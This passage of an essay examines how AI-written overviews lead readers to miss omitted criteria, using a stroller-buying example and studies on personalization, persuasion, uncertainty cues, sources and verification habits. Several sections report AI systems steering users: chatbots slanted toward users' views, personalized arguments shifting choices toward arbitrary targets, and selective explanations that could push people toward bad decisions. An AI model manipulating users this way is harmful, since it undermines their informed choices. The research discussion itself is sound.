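OpenAI's example changes how the advice is framed but not the advice itself. A system can also adapt its style, such as tone and length, or its content, meaning which options and criteria it includes. Coverage depends on content, but most of the recent experiments vary style or framing. They are therefore better evidence on whether personalization makes people accept an overview than on whether it makes them miss something.

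### When "missing" depends on the reader

The earlier predictions were for a fixed overview, which lists the same criteria for every reader. A personalized overview can rightly include the flat recline for the expectant mother and leave it out for the parent of a two-year-old. With accurate information about both readers, a system could give each a shorter list that covers more of what they need.

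The information may also be wrong. Suppose the buyer once asked the chatbot for a present for her two-year-old nephew, and it stored that she has a toddler. It could then leave out the recline for what looks like a good reason. Suppose also that a general overview contains 75% of the criteria that matter to her, an overview tailored to a correct profile contains 90%, and an overview tailored to a wrong profile contains 40%. Personalization then raises her expected coverage only if the profile is right more than (75 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40), or 70%, of the time. These figures are invented, and measuring the real ones would require a separate reference list for each kind of reader.

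Readers also lose a way of finding gaps. If one reader in 100 would notice that a fixed overview omits newborns, one of 1,000 readers almost certainly will, and can report it for everyone's benefit. When an overview is written for one person, the chance that its reader notices is 1%. If the buyer's sister asks the same question from her own account and gets a different list, they can't tell whether a difference is a mistake or a sensible adjustment to a family with two children. The buyer can still send her own list to her sister, which works as well as before, but she has to think of doing it.

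A system that infers the buyer's interests from her behavior may also miss what she overlooks. She lingers over folding because she knows she wants a stroller that folds. She doesn't linger over newborns because she doesn't know to, so the system can't infer that the subject matters to her. Selenite's diversity score makes the two suggestions differ from each other but not from what she has already read, so both could still be close to her existing interests. Restricting the suggestions to criteria she hasn't seen yet probably does more to broaden her view.

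It is harder to learn how much to trust a system that changes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports that its 192 participants built trust through experience and typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. If a reader checks 30 claims from an unchanging system and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that it errs less than about 10% of the time. If the system began using new information about her after the first 20 checks, only the last ten describe the current system, and the 10% limit rises to about 26%. Some of her earlier checks will still apply, since the new information won't affect every answer, but she can't tell how many.

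### One-sided questions

People may also use a conversational system to look for support for what they already believe. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a chatbot built on GPT-4, both of which drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

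The researchers compared how many queries favored the participant's existing view and how many opposed it. The net share in favor was 1.5% with web search, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with a version of the chatbot that cited its sources. At three or four queries per person, 15% is only about half a query. The chatbot group did not write more one-sided essays than the search group, and their attitudes did not shift more. But when participants then read two new articles, the chatbot groups preferred the one they agreed with by a wider margin than the search group did.

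Web search is also one-sided, because people choose which results to open. Participants in the web search group opened an average of 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it. Comparing only the queries therefore exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of search.

A second experiment with the chatbot is closer to personalization. For some participants, Sharma and colleagues removed the documents that opposed the person's view and instructed the chatbot to favor that view. The net share of one-sided queries was 42.9% in this group, compared with 15.6% for the neutral chatbot. A chatbot that leaned against the person's view had little effect, with a share of 12.3%.

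People noticed the slant when it went against them, but they did not rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. A buyer who already likes the compact model may similarly notice the slant in an overview that argues against it but consider one that favors it fair. These participants had opinions on public controversies, though, but a first-time parent may have no opinion about strollers to reinforce. The researchers also set the slant in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that a commercial system would drift toward a user's views on its own.

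### When showing less works better

A selective overview can also improve decisions. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A program recommended an answer, which was right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short note on how each fact in the case, such as the person's education, might have affected the program's prediction.

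In the first experiment, with 284 people, the notes did not significantly improve accuracy, whether participants received them all at once or one by one in random order. The researchers then built an algorithm to choose the notes. It worked in four steps:

1. Estimate what the person would decide alone, and combine this with the program's recommendation to get a target answer.
2. Show the note most likely to move the person toward the target, allowing for the notes that might follow it.
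3. Record whether the person agrees with the note, and update the estimate of what they will decide.
4. Stop when no remaining note is likely to help.

In a second experiment with 844 people, those who received the selected notes were more accurate on both tasks than those who received notes in random order, although they read only about three notes per case instead of five. They also followed the program's wrong recommendations less often than any other group that had the program. People with the selected notes still did better when the researchers gave everyone the same number of notes. On the reoffending task, however, they were not significantly more accurate than people who had the recommendation but no notes.

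The algorithm achieved this by showing mostly one side. For income, 64% of the notes it showed supported the program's recommendation when the recommendation matched the target, but only 11% did when it didn't match. A full set of notes would have had better coverage but been less useful, so a longer stroller overview isn't necessarily better.

But readers benefited only because the target was usually good. Li and colleagues warn that someone with a different target could use the same method to steer people toward bad decisions, for example by encouraging harsher treatment of a particular group. The researchers were able to check their targets against actual incomes and later offenses, but nobody has a record of which stroller was right for each family. A system that selected criteria this way might therefore have to learn from something else, such as which overviews pleased people.

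### Whether personalization raises trust

If a personalized overview seems to understand readers, they might trust it more and so check it less. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which personalization raised people's trust in AI health advice and in systems that recommend products. Two experiments from 2026 found no such effect on trust, and their results differ on whether personalization makes advice more persuasive.

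Rahman and colleagues asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three drug companies' stocks, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The chatbot argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers had assigned regardless of merit. For half the participants, it connected its arguments to details such as their job, income, household and values. In that group 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and the new rankings tended to be closer to the chatbot's. Matching the chatbot's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

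Participants whose arguments were personalized did not rate the chatbot as more trustworthy, intelligent or likely to be correct. They did report that it had influenced them more, so they were at least partly aware of its effect. Personalization changed how participants ranked the stocks, but their ratings of how likely they were to invest in each one moved toward the chatbot's favorite by the same amount with or without it. Perhaps people reordered stocks that they considered nearly equal.

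Yazan and colleagues got a different result with 407 people in Britain. Participants read that experts wanted a city to set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Some received explanations with analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies. When the assistant's tone was neutral, people's confidence in the experts fell about seven points less on a 100-point scale with these explanations than with plain ones. Personalization made no detectable difference to trust or to the final decision. In every version, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

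The two results may be compatible, because only some personal details bear on the decision. Income and household size affect how much risk an investor can take, but an analogy from gardening only makes an argument about flood barriers longer. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations matched to people's decision criteria made them agree with AI advice more often in two of three tasks. An overview that mentions the stroller buyer's third-floor apartment will therefore probably influence her more than one that explains strollers through her favorite sport.

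Neither experiment was designed to measure checking, but the stock study offers a hint. Its conversations were slightly shorter when the arguments were personalized, at 11.6 messages instead of 12.6. People may have asked fewer questions because they felt satisfied, or because the chatbot had already answered them. Personal habits may matter more than either. *The Decision to Verify* reports that some people always fact-check a chatbot's answers and others never do. If so, personalization could affect only the people in between. The paper also found that a warmer tone made people agree with wrong answers more often.

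### Advice that starts from the reader's values

Advice can be personalized without being sycophantic. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For example, if someone who values family above achievement were deciding whether to accept a promotion, one adviser would recommend declining because time with the children matters. Another would also recommend declining, but in order to stay free for a bigger offer later. The third would recommend accepting because the money would help the family.

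When choosing whom to ask for advice, 40% of the time participants picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite choice. They picked it about eight percentage points more often than the adviser that agreed with them on both values and choice. The preference is modest, since picking at random would give 33%. The researchers inferred the "opposite" choice from the questionnaire, so some participants may already have agreed with it.

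The preference weakened when participants imagined using the same advisers for new tasks. Thirty-eight percent rejected all three advisers when asked to choose one to act for them, compared with 12% when they only wanted advice.

An adviser of this kind might start with the stroller buyer's wish to travel and then argue for the full-size model, because a baby who can't lie flat can't travel in the compact one. That could correct her mistake without ignoring what she wants. But the same technique could also make a poor stroller sound like an expression of her values. Park and colleagues measured which adviser people preferred, not whether its advice was good.

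### The experiment that would settle it

None of the experiments described here removed one relevant criterion from a personalized overview and counted how many readers noticed. Rahman and colleagues deliberately gave every participant the same evidence. Sharma's experiment with an agreeable chatbot comes closest, because the researchers removed the opposing documents and participants did not reliably notice the slant. But the researchers also told the chatbot to favor one side, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the missing documents.

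Personalization could reduce omission errors even if it made readers less alert. Suppose a general overview covers 90% of the relevant criteria, and readers think of one in ten of the missing criteria themselves. They then overlook 9% of all relevant criteria. A personalized overview that made them too complacent to notice any gaps would still do better if it covered more than 91%. For readers who would have noticed half the gaps in the general overview, it would have to cover more than 95%. Personalization is therefore more likely to help a beginner, who would notice few gaps anyway, than an experienced parent, who would notice more.

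To measure the loss of vigilance, researchers could give expectant parents an overview that omits the flat recline, include personal details for half of them, and count how many in each group ask about newborns. They would need about 300 people per group to reliably detect a fall from 30% to 20%. The details would have to be something like the parent's job or city, because mentioning a due date might remind the parent to ask.

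## What gets readers to check

A reader can avoid a commission error by doubting a sentence she is reading, but to avoid an omission error she has to wonder what the text left out. Researchers have found several ways to make people check more, but a method that reduces one kind of error often doesn't reduce the other.

### Making people answer for the result

One old remedy is to hold people accountable. Mosier and colleagues tried this with their pilots, and it did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers had not caused that feeling, and pilots who are already careful may feel more accountable.

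Skitka's group had more success in a 2000 experiment with 181 people. Participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The pilots may have had less to gain from added accountability because they are already responsible for an aircraft at work.

The stroller buyer may have to explain her purchase to her partner, and she will probably check whatever she expects questions about. If she expects her partner to ask whether the stroller fits in an overhead locker, she'll look up the folded size. But if neither of them knows that newborns have to lie flat, she won't think to check whether the stroller allows it.

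### Telling people about automation bias

Skitka tested training, a reminder and a second crew member in one experiment. The 144 students each received one of three kinds of instruction, then flew the simplified cockpit alone or in pairs.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid's directives | 3.31 |
| You must check them, with an explanation of omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

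The explanation prevented about a third of the commission errors, but students who had heard it still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Ordering students to check had no reliable effect by itself, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each directive.

Nothing in the experiment changed the number of omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not report, although the training had described such errors and advised watching the gauges even when the aid was silent. I suspect that the aid's directives reminded trained students of this advice, and that they had no such reminder when it was silent.

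Having a second crew member reduced neither kind of error. Co-pilots watched the same screen and had 75 multiplication problems to work on. They may also have left the monitoring to the pilot. Skitka cites research in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Two parents reading the same overview could likewise each leave the checking to the other. The buyer's sister is more useful because she hasn't read the overview and has looked after two newborns.

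### Letting people see the aid fail

Experiencing an aid's failures got people to check it when explanations had not. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on the simulated life-support system and warned all of them that its aid could fail. During practice, the aid detected all ten faults for half of the students. It missed two for the others, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had caught.

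In the test that followed, the aid did not flag the tenth fault. Eighty percent of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had practiced with faults the aid didn't flag. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it). Experiencing one real miss had apparently been about as effective as the practice.

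The practice made students open more readings while the aid reported no problem, about 19 a minute compared with 14 in the other group. But it didn't reduce commission errors. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups.

An earlier experiment by the same team had the opposite result. Students who saw wrong diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor more closely when the aid reported nothing. People seem to learn which part of an aid failed and keep trusting the rest.

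Both experiments were small, though a gap between 80% and 18% is unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that a buyer who once caught a false claim about lockers has learned to check claims, but would have to discover an omission to learn to look for omissions. A teacher could arrange this by handing out an overview with a known gap, letting the class search for it and then revealing it. It is doubtful whether the lesson would carry over to other subjects. Bahner's students practiced on the system they later supervised, and they knew which readings to open. Someone who has learned what an overview of mattresses left out may read an overview of strollers more carefully but not know where to look for omissions.

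### Showing when the aid is unsure

Checking everything takes too long, so some aids are designed to show when a check is worthwhile. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

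Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The results show better use of doubtful advice but don't separate omission errors from commission errors.

*Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on a language model's answer when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites other studies in which signs of uncertainty helped people identify unreliable advice and think more deliberately. These signs help only if the model attaches them to the claims it is more likely to get wrong. A buyer who reads "I'm not certain this fits every airline's locker" has a good reason to look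 up the size. If the model hedged every sentence, she would have no more reason to check that one than the rest.

Expressing doubt about the sentences in an overview doesn't alert readers to what the model left out. The overview would need a separate line for that, such as "I have not considered the age of your child". The studies of expressed uncertainty described here did not test such a line.

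### Deciding before seeing the advice

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested whether people resist bad advice better when they have to think first. One of their "cognitive forcing functions" made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

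A later experiment shows how much over-reliance can remain. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answer again. Each person got two difficult logic problems from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. The researchers randomly showed people good or bad advice and paid a small bonus for right answers.

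People solved 36.0% of the logic problems correctly on their own and 46.1% after reading the model's advice. Since half of the advice was right, they would have scored about 50% by copying all of it. If they had always known whether to trust themselves or the model, they would have scored 62.1%. Answering first had not taught them to tell good advice from bad. However, everyone in the experiment answered first, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without doing so.

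Most of the participants also received one of three additions to the advice:

- a fixed reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem
- red and pink shading on words the model had been less sure of
- advice that led up to the answer without stating it, so that people had to work out the last step

All three methods reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but mostly by making people follow the model less often, whether it was right or wrong. Leaving the answer unstated helped people most in resisting bad advice across the two tasks, but they took significantly longer, and in the jar task it led some to ignore good advice as well. Shading had the least effect and made people like the advice less.

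Shading can also be hard to interpret. Bo and colleagues used strong red for words to which the model had given a probability below about 37%. A low probability can mean that the model doesn't know a fact, or that several words would have worked equally well. A buyer who sees "roomy" in red can't tell from the shading whether the model was unsure of the basket's size or could just as well have used a similar word, such as "spacious".

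Only the reminder improved people's judgment of when to follow the advice, and only on the logic problems. *PaperTrail* (2026) concludes that simple disclaimers can be effective, while *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) stresses that the three additions generally failed to improve people's judgment. The second reading seems safer to me because the improvement comes from only two logic problems. Bo's participants also saw the reminder only four times, whereas Skitka's students saw "Verify" beside every directive and did not benefit. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

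### Drawing attention to the important words

A gentler approach is to highlight the critical parts of a text and let readers judge them. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 students in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*. Each student saw a hospital's discharge instructions beside a version written by GPT-4o. The researchers altered critical medical details in three places in half of the cases, and bolded key passages for half of the participants. They repeated the experiment with 563 online workers and six altered places.

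Bold type had no significant effect on trust in either experiment, and it did not help people distinguish correct versions from altered ones. People trusted the correct versions more, but this difference was smaller among those who said they depended heavily on AI. By the second experiment's estimates, the difference disappeared for someone less than half a point above average on a five-point dependence scale, even though the original text was on the same screen.

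These results are weaker evidence about checking than they look, because Ahmed and colleagues asked how much people trusted the AI and did not count the errors participants found. Three of the four questions in the second experiment concerned AI in general, such as whether "AI tools are trustworthy", so a participant who caught all six errors could still have agreed. The bold type marked key passages whether they were right or wrong, so it did not show people which ones were doubtful. According to *PaperTrail*, highlighting based on confidence helped people catch errors in another laboratory study.

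In an overview, bold type could make omissions worse. It would direct the buyer's attention to what the model had already chosen to include.

### Sources and contradictions

The evidence for links to sources is better. In the larger experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people received eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions, each with an AI's answer. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

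| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 seconds |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 seconds |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 seconds |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 seconds |

Sources made people agree less with wrong answers and a little more with right ones, which most of the other remedies failed to do. With sources, people took about half a minute longer when the answer was wrong. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own.

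Sources without an explanation gave the best protection against wrong answers, so a provider might consider dropping the explanations. That would be a mistake for a system that is usually right. Compared with sources alone, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 percentage points and with wrong ones by 8.7. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, dropping the explanation improves people's accuracy only when

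8.7 × (1 − *p*) > 6.5 × *p*,

which means when *p* is below about 57%. For an AI that is right 91% of the time, the same figures give an accuracy of about 75% with both and 70% with sources alone. People may treat a better system differently, so these numbers are only a guide, but they show how a remedy can do harm by making people reject good advice.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the answer they were given was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. They still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the pages they opened were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Readers of Google's overviews get worse material, since the cited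 pages don't always support the claims.

People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted it. They agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not deliberately included them, so differences between the questions may account for some of the effect.

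Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them. The same idea might work for omissions. A chatbot could write its list of criteria three times and mark any that appeared in only one or two of the lists. I know of no trial of this.

### Money and feedback

If people skip checks to save effort, paying them for right answers should help. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people over-rely less when verification is more worthwhile. But when Shaw and Nave offered a bonus and feedback together, people still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers. Because the two were combined, their separate effects are unknown. Bo's bonuses did not prevent over-reliance either, but they were a weak test because they were only 26 cents or less.

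A parent buying a stroller already has hundreds of dollars at stake, so a further reward would add little incentive to check. She lacks feedback on what the overview left out, because nobody has a complete list of criteria to compare it with. For the same reason, an experimenter who wants to pay people for noticing missing items must first decide what is missing.

### A procedure for missing items

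Among the trials with language models, *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) comes closest to a remedy for omissions. It presents a tool for people making decisions from documents. The tool splits the model's reasoning into parts that the user can edit, including the purpose, assumptions and points of view. It also looks for evidence on each claim and labels that evidence as supporting, neutral or contradictory.

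Thirteen people each made one decision with the tool and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro, then wrote down their reasons. Raters who didn't know which system each person had used judged the reasons better with the tool. Visible assumptions could also expose a gap, as a line such as "assumes the child can sit up" would for the stroller buyer. But better reasons don't necessarily mean a more complete set of criteria, and a language model still produced the assumptions. Before building the tool, Chang and colleagues asked five professionals what kind of guidance they wanted, and four preferred direct recommendations. One liked getting "a concrete next step instead of a question". *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason help them spot flawed claims, so here too people may dislike the kind of guidance that helps them.

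Readers can do something similar without special software, in three steps.

1. **Write down your own criteria before reading anything.** Fischhoff's fault trees suggest that a list in front of people makes it harder to think of what is not on it, so the order matters. The buyer should picture particular occasions, such as the first walk home from the hospital and the flight in August, because people notice omissions more readily when they think in concrete terms. Five minutes is enough. If she strains to find ten more criteria and can't, she may wrongly conclude that few are left.
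2. **Read the overview and compare it with the list.** She adds what she hadn't thought of, which is usually most of it, and marks whatever she wrote down that the overview doesn't mention. She also marks the two or three claims that could change her choice.
3. **Compare both with a source the system did not choose.** This could be her sister, a midwife or a safety leaflet from the hospital. A link in the overview doesn't count, and neither does a page that the chatbot recommends.

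The first step protects her from omission errors that the overview would cause, because she won't forget what she has already written down as she reads, but it can't supply what she doesn't know. The third step can reveal a criterion missing from both lists, and can also help her catch a false claim. For the locker, she will also need the manufacturer's and airline's pages, because her sister is unlikely to know the airline's limits.

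Some invented numbers illustrate how much each step might contribute. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 buyers get an overview that lacks a decisive criterion. A buyer who only reads the overview has a 10% chance of thinking of the missing criterion, and one who writes her own list first has a 15% chance. As before, the sister would spot it 60% of the time, and the buyer would find it 20% of the time by reading buying guides for an hour.

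| What the buyer does | Buyers per 1,000 who overlook the criterion | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the overview | 45 | None |
| Writes her own list first | 43 | 5 minutes |
| Writes her own list, then phones her sister | 17 | 15 minutes |
| Writes her own list, then reads buying guides | 34 | 65 minutes |

If the loss is $300 and time is worth $20 an hour, the list and the phone call save the average buyer $8.40 and cost her $5. The buying guides are not worth the hour they take. Almost all of the benefit comes from calling the sister, because a first-time parent has little to write down. For a parent who would have put the criterion on her own list 60% of the time, the list alone would cut the number from 45 to 20, if reading the overview would otherwise have made her forget it.

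None of the trials described here tested asking readers to list their own criteria before reading an overview. Bo's participants committed to an answer first, which is different from listing criteria, and it left them poor at judging advice. A buyer whose short list matches the overview might become more confident that both are complete. It is also unclear how many people would bother to write a list, since none of Selenite's eight users pressed a button for more criteria. A useful first trial would give a group of first-time parents an overview with a known gap and ask half of them to write their own list before reading it.

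### Moving the work to the provider

If 10,000 parents each spend 15 minutes checking the same overview of strollers, they spend 2,500 hours in total. One employee of the company that runs the chatbot could compile a thorough list of stroller criteria in perhaps a week and correct any omissions for everyone. A tester with a reference list also routinely finds gaps that readers rarely find.

Providers could therefore test the coverage of their overviews and publish the results by subject, as the Selenite paper did for ten topics. They would have to draw the reference list from a source other than web reviews, since Selenite scored 100% on strollers without an entry for newborns. A provider could ask a few hundred parents who bought a stroller six months earlier what they wish they had known.

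An overview could also include a notice of what the system did not look at, such as "Based on general buying guides. Airline rules and the child's age not considered." This would give the reader something like the specification that a pilot has for a warning lamp. A vague notice would probably do little, because people gave far too small a share to the fault trees' line for "all other problems." A specific notice gives the reader a question to ask. But it can list only the gaps that the system or its makers know about, and readers may learn to skip it.

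Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement, so the article doesn't cover an ordinary overview of strollers. The Act originally set most of these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

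Making readers aware of automation bias also has limited value, because Skitka's training did not reduce omission errors. If the same holds for AI-written overviews, a recruiter with that training will question more of what an AI's summary of a job applicant contains but still not ask about a qualification it left out.

Courts can also put pressure on providers. In June 2026 a court in Munich ruled in a case about false statements in Google's overviews. Someone suing over a false statement can quote it and disprove it, but a buyer harmed by a missing criterion would first have to show that the overview should have included it. If providers are liable only for false statements, they have a reason to write shorter and vaguer overviews, which would contain fewer errors but more gaps.

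The main objection is that only readers know what matters to them. A provider can't know that the buyer flies to see her parents every August or lives on the third floor. A coverage test that counts every criterion equally could give a high score to a list that is useless to her. An overview that covered every possible need would be too long to read.

I find the objection convincing for needs that readers know they have, but much weaker for needs they don't know about. The buyer could not have asked for a flat recline, for example, though thousands of other parents need one too. In some cases, the reader and the chatbot both have to contribute. If the chatbot asked how old the child will be before it wrote the list, the buyer would have to give the age, but she would not have to know why it mattered.
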